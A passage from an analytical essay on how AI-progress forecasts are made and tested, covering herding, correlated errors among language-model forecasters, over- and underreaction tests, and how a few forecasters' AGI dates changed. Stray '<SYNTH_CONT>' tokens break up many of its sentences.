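| Philosophy, cognitive science and other academic fields (20) | 33% | 35% |
| Forecasting (7) | 30% | 15% |

Only the AI group's error was statistically significant, and the seven forecasters were too few to test. Caviola and Saad suggest possible reasons for the error. Social pressure may discourage people from voicing early dates, making such views seem rarer than they are. Experts may have thought they knew something their peers didn't. Or the survey may have attracted people who take digital minds seriously, while the respondents were guessing about the field as a whole.

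The survey shows how herding could distort forecasts, though it doesn't show that anyone herded. Suppose everyone reports a figure one-fifth of the way from their own belief to what they think their group believes. An AI expert who believes 50% and thinks their group believes 32% would report about 46%. A forecaster who believes 15% and thinks their group believes 30% would report 18%. The gap between the groups would shrink from 35 points to 28, although neither group had tried to agree with the other.

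A researcher who measured distance from the actual median would also misclassify the AI expert. She moved toward what she thought was the consensus, but her forecast of 46% is four points from the true median of 50%, so she would appear to have moved away from it. Surveys can avoid this mistake by asking each person to guess the group's median, so that the researcher can measure distance from the consensus that person had in mind.

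One survey participant also deferred to a published figure, taking a lower bound of 0.1% on the chance of digital minds by 2030 from a paper by Jeff Sebo and Robert Long. Caviola and Saad point out that Sebo and Long thought the chance was much higher and used 0.1% to be generous to skeptics. The survey's median answer for 2030 was 20%.

### Language models as forecasters

Language models now make forecasts and help people make theirs, so they could add a common source of error. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, on many topics besides AI. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed the 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

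With this correlation of 0.77 in place of one-third, the formula for people answering one question makes three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. However, the correlation overstates how alike the models' reasoning is, because errors in forecasting the same event all depend on its outcome. If two forecasters each give a 40% or 60% chance of heads at random for a series of coin flips, their answers are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.96, because both are far too low whenever the coin lands heads and far too high whenever it lands tails. Spiro compares 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but the comparison may be unfair if the human figures come from a different kind of question.

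Studies that avoid this problem give better evidence of similarity between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard. Almost all pairs agreed more often than they would by chance, and more accurate models had more correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

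Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, compared newer models' probabilities on 113 questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model that the researchers had trained for forecasting differed more. The researchers then searched for the best team of five forecasts, scoring 0 points for answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the best team's score by about 1.7 points, although Grok 4 ranked only third by itself. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. The researchers calculated no confidence intervals, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers.

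The models didn't see one another's forecasts, so they couldn't defer to one another or herd. They agree because they share evidence, having learned from much the same text, and perhaps because companies train them in similar ways.

#### Whether the models influence people

Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to human forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The community prediction tended to move toward what the models would have predicted, but both were also moving toward the truth. After Spiro allowed for this, the community prediction moved only about 0.2 points toward the models' for every 10 points between them, and the data are consistent with anything from 0.3 points away to 0.7 points toward.

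The null result isn't very reassuring. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Spiro thinks about 500 questions would be needed. The result is also weak evidence about forecasters in late 2026, because the "after" measurement was the first prediction recorded from February 2023 onward. In early 2023, few people had used a chatbot for long, and the three models in the study didn't yet exist.

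Human influence on AI forecasts is easier to document than the reverse, because people who build forecasting bots can describe what they built. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 prizewinners from a recurring tournament for such bots. Several had built bots that started from the human community prediction, until the platform turned off access to it. One of these builders had told his bot to begin with the community's figure, judge how strong it was, and adjust it for the news. The builders chose this deference deliberately, and it is a sensible strategy for winning.

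The same builder said he mostly checked his bot's answers when they were very different from the community prediction. If he corrects the mistakes he finds this way, errors far from the consensus disappear while errors close to it remain. The bot's forecasts will then move toward the consensus even though its program never refers to it. Human forecasters who double-check only their surprising conclusions would shift their own forecasts in the same way.

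### Tests that need no outcome

A researcher who can't wait for outcomes can test for herding by comparing the answers of people who face different pressures. This works for long-range questions, including when AGI will arrive, and a single question can be enough.

One test compares named and anonymous answers. A researcher asks a group of experts on the same day when AI will reach a particular milestone, and tells a random half that their names will appear beside their answers. The named answers will be closer together if career concerns make people herd, and further apart if people want to stand out. The assignment must be random because experts who volunteer to be named probably differ from those who don't.

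If the answers follow a bell curve, detecting a 20% narrower spread takes about 160 people in each half, so LEAP's 339 experts would be enough. But some people give AI dates centuries from now, which gives the answers a long tail, so the researcher should compare the logarithms of the waiting times or use more people.

Another test for herding compares early and late answers. In one Metaculus project, described in *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024), the site revealed the crowd's forecast only after ten people had answered. If seeing it influenced people, later answers should be closer together than the first ten and should bunch at the displayed figure, which on Metaculus is the median. According to *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023), forecasters can see the median and quartiles, but while a question is open the site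 usually hides its other combined forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records.

News can ruin this comparison. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), the AI Digest survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through. o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%, and later respondents gave much higher forecasts than earlier ones. A researcher who didn't know about o3 might mistake this difference for herding. It is safer to compare answers from just before and just after the crowd's forecast appears. This can work on popular questions, since one in Dillon's analysis attracted 16 forecasters within a day of opening. The first people to answer may still be more eager or better informed than the rest.

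Comparing the same people's forecasts before and after they see the consensus removes that difference, but the kind of noise Clements described can still look like herding. The researcher therefore needs a control group that answers twice without seeing the consensus.

A combined experiment could separate noise, deference and herding. Suppose a researcher selects forecasters whose first, private answers average 2030, assigns them at random to four groups, and asks them again. Two groups see a consensus forecast of 2036 before they answer again. One of these groups and one of the other two know that their second answers will be public. The invented results below show each group's average second answer.

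| | Private second answer | Public second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Not shown the consensus | 2031 | 2031 |
| Shown a consensus of 2036 | 2033 | 2034.5 |

Forecasts from the groups that did not see the consensus moved by one year, which is noise. Forecasts from those who saw it and answered privately moved two years further, which is deference. Forecasts from those who saw it and answered publicly moved another year and a half, which is herding. If public answers had also been later than private ones among the groups that did not see the consensus, the named forecasters would have been herding toward what they imagined the consensus to be. Asking everyone to guess the group's median would help to confirm this.

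With 339 experts, each of the four groups would have about 85 people, enough to detect a spread about a quarter narrower in one group than in another. LEAP's question about how many panelists will choose "rapid progress" in 2030 would be a poor choice for this test, because an honest answer is a forecast of the panel's opinion. Seeing that opinion should change people's answers a great deal, even if none of them cares what the others think of them.

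## Testing whether forecasters react too much or too little to recent progress

Forecasters can react too much or too little to news even if they ignore one another. Several prominent AI forecasters moved their predicted dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. To judge whether these changes were too large or too small, a researcher first needs to know how a sound forecast should change.

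### The no-drift rule

A sound forecaster should not expect her probability for a fixed event to rise or fall on average. If she gives a 40% chance that AI will pass a certain test by the end of 2028 but expects to say 50% next month, she already has reason to say 50% now. She can still expect to change her mind. If next month's results are equally likely to move her to 60% or 20%, the average is 40%, so 40% is the right figure today. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

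A forecast can obey the rule and still fall every day. The blogger Scott Alexander was suspicious of a Metaculus question whose probability had dropped almost daily, because investors would soon notice a share price that did the same. His suspicion prompted an analysis, *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, and one of its readers replied with a counterexample. Someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day for ten days, and forecasters give the chance that a zero will come up. The forecast starts at 65%. After one day without a zero it falls to 61%, then to 57% and 52% over the next two, and it reaches 0% if no zero comes up in the ten days.

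No forecaster made a mistake here. On the first day, the forecast has a 90% chance of falling 3.9 points and a 10% chance of rising 34.9 points, which average out to no change. No zero appears in any of the ten days 35% of the time, so a forecast that falls every day is common. To test for over- or underreaction, a researcher therefore needs many questions, including the ones where the event happened.

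The rule also limits how often large jumps should occur. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 23% chance. If she later raises her forecast to 50%, the event should then happen half the time. She should therefore reach 50% at most 46% of the time, because otherwise the event would happen more than 23% of the time and her first forecast would have been too low. A single jump from 23% to 50% is consistent with sound forecasting, but a forecaster who makes such jumps on most questions is overreacting.

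The rule applies to probabilities but not to log-odds, which some researchers use instead. Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A forecaster at 10% who is equally likely to move to 19% or to 1% obeys the rule, because those average 10%. But her log-odds start at −2.2 and move to either −1.5 or −4.6, which average −3.0, so a test that used log-odds would find a downward drift even though her probability has no expected change.

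### Does one revision predict the next?

The simplest test correlates each revision of a forecast with the same person's next revision for the same event. Someone who underreacts will probably move again in the same direction as she absorbs the rest of the evidence, so the correlation will be positive. Someone who overreacts will probably move back toward her earlier forecast, so it will be negative. The test doesn't require knowing the outcome, so it suits forecasts of events decades away.

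*Lumpy Forecasts* (Baley and Turén, 2024) applied this test to professional forecasts of US inflation from 2010 to 2019. Each year, about 100 forecasters predicted the same year-end figure every month, so they could revise their forecasts for up to a year. The correlation between successive revisions was −0.043, or −0.107 excluding months in which a forecaster made no change. At −0.107, a forecaster who raised her figure by the typical 0.25 percentage points would on average lower it by about 0.03 at her next change, so any overreaction was slight.

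A negative correlation between successive revisions may not reflect overreaction, because the kind of noise Clements described has the same effect. Suppose a forecaster's warranted revisions have a standard deviation of two years, and each forecast she publishes also contains a random error that has a standard deviation of one year and disappears by the next month. Her successive revisions will have a correlation of −0.17 even though she weighs every piece of news correctly.

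Forecasters may also publish less often than they change their minds. In Baley and Turén's data, forecasters revised in only 43% of months, though a new inflation report came out every month. They revised less often toward the end of the year, when they had the most information. Consulting firms revised 1.4 times as often as universities, which Baley and Turén attribute to universities caring more about stable forecasts. An AI researcher whose published forecast hasn't moved for two years may likewise have changed her mind without announcing it.

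The Metaculus analysis used the same test on daily changes in the community prediction for about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. In general, a question that rose one day tended to fall the next, probably because a few noisy forecasts can move the community prediction when a question has few forecasters. The questions with the most predictions had slight momentum, with a correlation of very roughly 0.1. If such a question rose by two points one day, its expected rise the next day would be about 0.2 points. Over two days, these forecasts tended to reverse slightly instead. The analyst was not completely convinced that the momentum existed, and Dillon's separate study had found none.

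These results are reassuring about the website, but they provide little evidence about AI timeline forecasts. The questions covered all topics, and the analysis tested for patterns over days, whereas people may take months to absorb a change in the pace of AI progress.

Momentum in a community prediction wouldn't prove that individuals underreact. Alexander suggested a mechanical cause. Suppose 100 people say 80%, and then events make 10% the right answer. If ten new people arrive each day and say 10%, the average falls to 74% on the first day, 68% on the second, and so on. Each newcomer is right, and the average falls predictably only because the first 100 people haven't updated their forecasts.

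### Does a revision predict the error?

The second test uses outcomes. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, regressed forecast errors on forecast revisions:

outcome − forecast = a + b × revision

A sound forecaster's errors are uncorrelated with her revisions, so b is zero. If b is positive, outcomes tend to fall further in the direction she revised, which means she underreacted. If b is negative, she overreacted.

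The slope b also measures how far forecasters over- or underreact. If a forecaster starts from an honest forecast and always moves k times as far as the evidence warrants, b is (1 − k)/k, so k is 1/(1 + b). Suppose she moves her forecast from 2036 to 2031 and the milestone arrives in 2033. Her revision is minus five years and her error is plus two, a ratio of −0.4, so k is 1.67 because she moved five years when three were warranted. If she had moved only to 2035, the ratio would be +2 and k would be one-third. A single outcome may reflect luck, but the regression averages this out over many questions.

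The constant a also separates slow reactions from general pessimism. Todd found that most groups had underestimated AI progress over 18 months, but this doesn't prove that they underreacted to news. Suppose a forecaster raises one benchmark forecast from 30% to 40% and the score turns out to be 60%, then lowers another from 40% to 35% and the score turns out to be 55%. Both forecasts were 20 points too low, even though she had raised one and lowered the other, so her slope is zero and her constant is 20. She is too pessimistic about AI progress but reacts to news about as much as she should.

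#### Why a group can underreact when its members overreact

Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied the test to the average inflation forecast of US professional forecasters and found a slope of about 1.2, which by the formula means the average moved only about 45% as far as it should have. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) applied the test to both individual and average forecasts of a range of economic variables. Individuals typically overreacted, while their average forecasts typically underreacted.

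Both results can be true because each forecaster has only part of the evidence. In the running example, the old consensus is 2036. Suppose the truth is 2030. The forecasters' private signals are scattered around 2030, and each is as precise as the old consensus, so each forecaster gives her signal half the weight. Some honest forecasts are too early and others too late, but they average 2033 because the random errors in the signals cancel. The average has moved three years and is still three years from the truth, which is a slope of 1. No forecaster has underreacted, because each was right to be cautious about her own signal, but the average of many signals is much more reliable than any one of them.

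Now suppose each forecaster overreacts and gives her signal a weight of three-quarters. The average moves to 2031.5, which still isn't far enough. The table shows the slopes each weight would produce over many questions.

| Weight on her own signal | Slope for individuals | Slope for the group average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (too little) | +0.25 | +1.50 |
| 0.50 (honest) | 0 | +1.00 |
| 0.75 (too much) | −0.33 | +0.33 |
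| 1.00 (ignores the consensus) | −0.50 | 0 |

A researcher who has only survey medians could therefore conclude that AI experts react too little even if each of them reacts too much. This problem is smaller when all the news is public. If everyone reads the same report and learns nothing else, they all have the same signal, so no errors cancel and the group's slope equals the individuals' slope. The average reaction to METR's report on Anthropic is therefore better evidence about individuals than the average reaction to a year of scattered private impressions.

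Bordalo and colleagues attribute individual overreaction to a habit of exaggerating the probability of outcomes that recent news has made more likely. Baley and Turén doubt that this bias is needed to explain the result. They built a model of forecasters who weigh evidence soundly but incur a penalty each time they change a published figure, and who also care how far they are from the consensus. The test gave a negative slope for these simulated forecasters, as it does for real ones. A negative slope is therefore good evidence of overreaction in published forecasts but weaker evidence of overreaction in forecasters' beliefs.

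### Experiments with known answers

Economists can't know exactly how far an inflation forecast should have moved. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, avoided this problem by generating random series for which they could calculate the best forecast. They showed participants the past values of a series and asked them to predict future ones. Each series followed a rule like the one described earlier, in which a fraction φ of any departure from the average carries over to the next period. The researchers varied φ from 0 to 1.

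Participants gave too much weight to the latest value. They overreacted more when φ was low and when they forecast further ahead. Suppose the average is 1, the latest value is 2, and φ is 0.5. The best forecast is 1.5 for the next period and 1.06 for four periods ahead. Someone who treats φ as 0.8 will predict 1.8 and 1.41, which are too high by 0.3 and 0.35.

AI timelines have a long horizon, which made overreaction worse in the experiment, and an unknown φ. The experiment shows which mistake people tend to make when they have only numbers, but AI forecasters also have reasons to think that a fast year will or won't continue.

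### The record of two AI forecasters

No group of AI forecasters has published enough revisions of long-range forecasts for a proper test, but two people have come closer than most. The AI Futures Project published a history of Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median dates for AGI, the dates by which they thought it had a 50% chance of arriving. The project defines AGI here as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which it calls TED-AI. When a forecast gives only a year, such as 2030, the project treats it as the middle of that year.

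The first table lists each change in Kokotajlo's median, along with what the figure referred to.

| Date of forecast | Median | Change | What it referred to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | | Human-level AI, inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 20 years earlier | The same, inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 20 years earlier | The "point of no return" |
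| August 2021 | 2029 | 1 year earlier | "AI timelines" |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 2 years earlier | "Overall timelines" |
| February 2025 | 2028 | 1 year later | AGI |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 1.5 years later | AGI |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 6 months later | "Around 2030, lots of uncertainty" |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 5 months later | TED-AI |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | 1.5 years earlier | TED-AI |
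| August 2026 | November 2028 | 8 months earlier | TED-AI, if development goes as fast as possible |

A reader of the update by Kokotajlo and colleagues took the April figure from a chart, and it fits their statement that the date had moved about a year and a half earlier. The August figure comes from a reader's quotation of it in a comment to the AI Futures Project.

Lifland's history is shorter but gives more reasons.

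| Date of forecast | Median | Change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | | Similar to Holden Karnofsky's view |
| July 2022 | 2050 | 10 years earlier | AI did much better on two benchmarks than he expected |
| January 2024 | 2038 | 12 years earlier | Probably faster progress, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | 3 years earlier | Partly the people around him |
| December 2024 | 2032 | 3 years earlier | An early version of his team's model, and test results |
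| April 2025 | 2031 | 1 year earlier | Finished versions of the model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | 2 years later | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools can slow people down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | 2 years later | A new model's early results |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | 1.5 years earlier | Faster progress in AI coding |

The table omits Lifland's January 2026 forecast of January 2035 because it may differ from "2035" only through the project's practice of treating a year given without a month as the middle of that year.

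#### Counting the runs

Kokotajlo's first four revisions moved his forecast earlier, the next four moved it later, and the last two moved it earlier again. These ten revisions form three runs, or unbroken series in the same direction. If the six moves earlier and four moves later had come in random order, three or fewer runs would occur in 10 of the 210 possible orders, or about 5% of the time. This looks like underreaction, because he seems to have kept moving in small steps toward a date that the evidence already supported.

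The result depends on which entries count as revisions. Two of the four moves to later dates were half a year or less, which is about the precision of the figures. "Around 2030", for example, is not precise to the month. The same reader noticed that Kokotajlo's August median for a superhuman AI researcher was December 2028, a month after his median for TED-AI, which should come at the same time or later, so errors of about a month should be expected. Without the two small moves, there are six revisions to earlier dates and two to later ones, still in three runs. A random order would produce three or fewer runs 29% of the time. The same is true for Lifland, whose eight revisions have the same split and number of runs.

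The two records can't be pooled as independent evidence. Kokotajlo wrote in February 2025 that he had revised his forecast mainly because of an argument Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been developing, and he and Lifland now publish forecasts from the same model. With nine pairs of successive revisions, a correlation would have to be about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. Detecting a correlation of 0.2, nearly twice that found among inflation forecasters, would take about 200 independent pairs.

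If anything, the last two years look like overreaction. Kokotajlo's median moved about 3.5 years later between January 2025 and January 2026, then 2.1 years earlier by August 2026. Lifland's moved 3.5 years later between April 2025 and January 2026, then 1.5 years earlier in April 2026. But a sound forecaster would make similar revisions after news of slow progress one year and fast progress the next, and one reversal is too little evidence to distinguish this from overreaction.

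#### When everyone moves together

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) compiled the repeated forecasts of a larger set of people who had given dates with some measure of uncertainty. Most moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. Everyone who changed their dates in 2025 except Todd moved them later, including the Metaculus community, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Everyone who changed their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

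So many people moving together is not evidence of overreaction or underreaction. The no-drift rule concerns one person's successive revisions, and shared news should move all sound forecasters the same way. The sample contains three periods of shared news, so it is closer to three observations than to twenty. The chart also mixes definitions of AGI, and its author had to guess some of the ranges and round the forecasts to four dates.

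Its author added that the history of other people's changes gave intuitions about future updates, and that these were a reason to update now. This applies the no-drift rule, under which a forecaster who can predict the direction of her next revision should revise her forecast immediately.

Mowshowitz thought forecasters were late to react to progress in 2026, and their forecasts that year do look somewhat like a slow correction. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 in January to mid-2028 in April (Kokotajlo and colleagues), and then to November 2027 in August (Lifland and colleagues). Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030. In November both expected the superhuman researcher, an even more capable AI, to arrive in 2027. Both forecasters thus moved toward earlier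 dates three times, but three moves in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time if earlier and later moves were equally likely.

### Problems with the dates

Even a long series of published medians would be hard to test, for reasons that have nothing to do with how many there are.

#### The question changes

Kokotajlo's two largest apparent revisions, of 20 years each, are the least reliable. The first comes from Metaculus answers in which he raised his chance of human-level AI by 2040 from 30% to 40%. The project converted these into medians of 2070 and 2050, marking each "maybe". Assuming a constant yearly chance instead gives medians of about 2061 and 2047, a revision of 14 years. The second revision compares a forecast of human-level AI with a forecast of a point of no return, after which people could no longer change the outcome. That point could come before or after human-level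 AI, so part of the apparent revision may come from comparing forecasts of different events.

Forecasters can also change how they interpret a question while its wording stays the same. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues said they had never been clear about whether they were forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed development down. Some had assumed the first and some the second. From then on, they all assumed that AI would progress as fast as was technically feasible. Someone who had previously allowed for government intervention would now give an earlier date without having learned anything about AI. A researcher might mistake this for a reaction to recent progress, and the new date might seem to confirm that the forecaster's dates were getting steadily earlier.

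#### A median date drifts by itself

The no-drift rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to a median date. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any year in which it hasn't arrived yet. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after n years is 0.9^n, which falls to one-half after 6.6 years, so in January 2026 her median is the middle of 2032. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2026 and she keeps the same 10% estimate, her median in January 2027 is the middle of 2033. As long as she keeps that estimate, her median moves a year later with each year that passes without AGI.

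A researcher who ran the first test on the forecaster's medians would find that every revision moved later and conclude that she was slow to accept how long AGI would take. Each year there is a one-in-ten chance that AGI arrives, which would move her median about six years earlier. Even including that chance, her median moves later by about 0.3 years per year on average.

The drift can be faster for someone who thinks AGI will come either soon or much later. Suppose that in January 2025 a forecaster gives a 15% chance to each of the years 2025, 2026 and 2027, and 5% to each of the next eleven. Her median is the end of 2028. If 2025 passes without AGI, she has to rule out that year and scale up the remaining probabilities, which moves her median a year and a half later, to the middle of 2030.

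Kokotajlo's median moved about 3.5 years later during 2025, so drift could explain a good part of the change but probably not all of it. He gave other reasons, including a slowdown in the gains from training larger models and events running behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Earlier, his median had stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, so the forecast date came about two years closer. He must have thought the news was good enough to cancel the drift, although the unchanged median looks like no reaction. For the same reason, the earlier dates of 2026 were larger updates than they appear.

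### Comparing probabilities for a fixed date

The remedy is to compare the probabilities a person gives at different times that the same thing will happen by the same date. Kokotajlo's forecasts allow a rough comparison for the end of 2027. In January 2025 his median was 2027, which implies at least a 50% chance by then. The comment on the August update gives his next two figures as 25% and 23%. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave the range of the team's probabilities for TED-AI before 2028, and his figure must lie within it.

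| Date of forecast | Median for AGI | Chance by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2027 | 50% or more |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | 25% |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | 23% |
| November 2026 | Not stated | 35% to 65% |

Between April and August, Kokotajlo's median moved eight months earlier, while his probability of AGI by the end of 2027 fell by two points. He had become more bullish only about 2028 and later. Four months without AGI would by themselves have reduced the chance for 2027, and he evidently saw little to offset that. A researcher would find a second consecutive move in the same direction by testing his medians, but almost no change by testing his probabilities for 2027.

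The probabilities also give a fairer view of November's abrupt change. If Kokotajlo's 23% in August was right, the chance that his forecast would at some point reach 35% was at most 66%. The limit was 46% for reaching 50%, and 35% for reaching 65%. Even the largest jump allowed by the team's range is not, on its own, a sign of overreaction. We will know by the end of 2027 whether the event happened, but a single outcome can't show whether he moved too far, since an event with a sound forecast of 50% is as likely to happen as not.

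Fixed dates also make some older forecasts comparable. In 2021 Lifland gave a bit more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and in July 2022 he gave about 20%. This revision of ten percentage points or less is easier to interpret than a median that moved from 2060 to 2050, and it doesn't require guessing how he spread the remaining probability over the rest of the century. One reader asked the AI Futures Project to publish how its forecasters' whole distributions had changed over time, which would let a researcher check any fixed date.

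The best data for a real test will probably come from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP question about AI's impact in 2040, because the year is fixed. After the third round of answers, due in 2027, each panelist who stays will have made two successive revisions. These revisions won't be independent, because all the panelists will have seen the same AI news. A researcher can partly correct for this by subtracting the panel's average revision in each round from each panelist's own. The test is then whether the panelists who moved furthest from the average in the first revision tended to move back in the second.

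This test would show whether individuals overreact relative to their peers, but it wouldn't detect a mistake shared by the whole panel, such as treating one fast year as the new normal. Detecting a shared mistake requires comparing the forecasts with outcomes, or judging separately whether forecasters should have extended the trend.

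## Judging when a trend in AI progress should be extended

A forecaster who extends a trend is wrong only if the trend changes. To judge how well extending trends works, a researcher needs cases where people extended them, cases where they chose not to, and the outcomes. AI forecasting has produced a few of each since the end of 2024.

### One year of forecasts and results

The AI Digest survey asked 421 people where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The table gives the median forecasts for five benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) and for AI companies' revenue, as Epoch AI reported them. The last column divides the actual gain by the gain the median forecaster expected.

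| Measure | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench (hacking-competition problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
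| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.27 |

The starting figures for RE-Bench, SWE-bench and FrontierMath include the scores of OpenAI's o3 model.

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two measures, too low on three and too high on one. Half of the forecasters expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, so the group was hardly skeptical of AI progress.

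Forecasts for Cybench were further off than those for any other benchmark. A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI found two common reasons for the low ones. Some people ignored the trend in scores and argued that the problems were hard. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about good results because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny.

Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified erred the other way. Respondents pointed out that o3 had already reached 72%, that companies trained hard for this benchmark, and that scores usually climb quickly through the middle of the range before they flatten. They therefore forecast a score close to the ceiling, which they put at about 90%. But the many models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had together solved 87% of the problems, so the median forecast of 88% required a single model to solve more problems than all of them combined.

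A score can't exceed 100%, so log-odds measure the speed of improvement more fairly than percentage points. In log-odds, the median forecast implied a gain of about 1.1 on both Cybench and SWE-bench. The actual gain was 2.1 on Cybench and 0.5 on SWE-bench. A forecast based on a general sense of how fast benchmarks improve would have missed both results.

The revenue forecasts extended a trend and still fell far short. Many respondents wrote that revenue would keep growing two- or threefold a year. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion, and applying the same multiple to that total would have given a forecast of $21.8 billion. The outdated starting figure explains part of the miss, and the rest came from growth speeding up to about 4.8-fold in 2025.

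### Simple trend models for other technologies

Six outcomes in one year can't show whether extending trends works in general. Energy technologies have a longer record. Meng and colleagues (2021) compared cost forecasts collected from experts for six of these technologies with forecasts from two simple rules, in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. Under Moore's law, costs fall by a steady percentage each year. Under Wright's law, they fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles.

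Meng and colleagues made the rule-based forecasts using only the data available in various past years, then compared these and the expert forecasts with actual costs in 2019. The rules did better than the experts overall, but both underestimated progress in almost all the technologies, much as the AI Digest respondents underestimated revenue. The experts also tended to give narrower ranges than the rules for costs in 2030.

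Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, didn't test experts. They measured how quickly a trend forecast goes bad. They took 53 technologies, repeatedly fitted Moore's law to a stretch of past data, and forecast the years that followed. In their model, costs fall at a steady average rate but also receive random shocks that never reverse. In its simplest version, the variance of the forecast error is proportional to

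τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of data behind the trend. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated slope, which does more damage the further the line runs. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so a forecast that reaches further ahead than its data reach back is mostly a bet on the slope.

The fast trend in METR's time horizons dates from about 2024, so m, the number of years of data behind the trend, is roughly 2.5. A five-year extension then has a typical error 3.3 times that of a one-year extension, and two-thirds of the variance of the five-year error comes from uncertainty about the slope. These figures assume that AI progress behaves like the cost of solar panels, which nobody has shown, and that the slope doesn't change.

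### The time-horizon forecasts of 2026

People who extend a trend also have to choose which stretch of it to extend. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours on April 20 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling every 7.1 months. METR's original estimate of the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 was also about seven months. By spring 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues had shortened their estimate from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5, because METR had revised its measure, new models had stayed on the fast trend seen since 2024, and they had looked more closely at the older data.

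The table extends each rate to December 31, first from the survey's starting figure and then from the 3.1 hours that METR reported on May 8.

| Doubling time | From 1.5 hours on April 20 | From 3.1 hours on May 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 months (LEAP experts) | 3.4 hours | 6.6 hours |
| 5.5 months | 4.3 hours | 8.3 hours |
| 4.5 months | 5.5 hours | 10.3 hours |
| 4 months | 6.4 hours | 12.0 hours |

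The left-hand column is probably too low, because the 1.5-hour record was set some time before the survey opened. The right-hand column is probably too high, because a model that has just set a record tends to be above the trend. Even so, the gap between the columns is wider than the gap between neighboring rates, so over eight months the starting point matters as much as the slope.

The experts' longer-range forecast departed from every recent trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours, and the median expert gave even odds of 2030 or earlier. Eight hours is only 1.2 doublings beyond 3.4 hours, so the two medians imply that each doubling after 2026 would take between 2.4 and 3.2 years. The superforecasters said 2028, which still implies a sharp slowdown. Forecasters may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, but they should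 recognize when their forecasts imply one.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast that shows which trend she chose to extend. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the longest 50% time horizon in January was about five hours, and the long-run rate implied a little under 20 hours by December. She raised that to 24 hours because recent progress might be faster, and put her 20th percentile at 15 hours and her 80th at 40. In February a new model's time horizon was measured at about 12 hours, and in March she guessed that the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

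METR's next major update came on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of those tasks was doubling every 3.6 months. If this is a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, it matches the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. Growing from five hours to 40 in about a year takes three doublings, or one every four months. Cotra's January forecast was too low, and her March guess looks too high.

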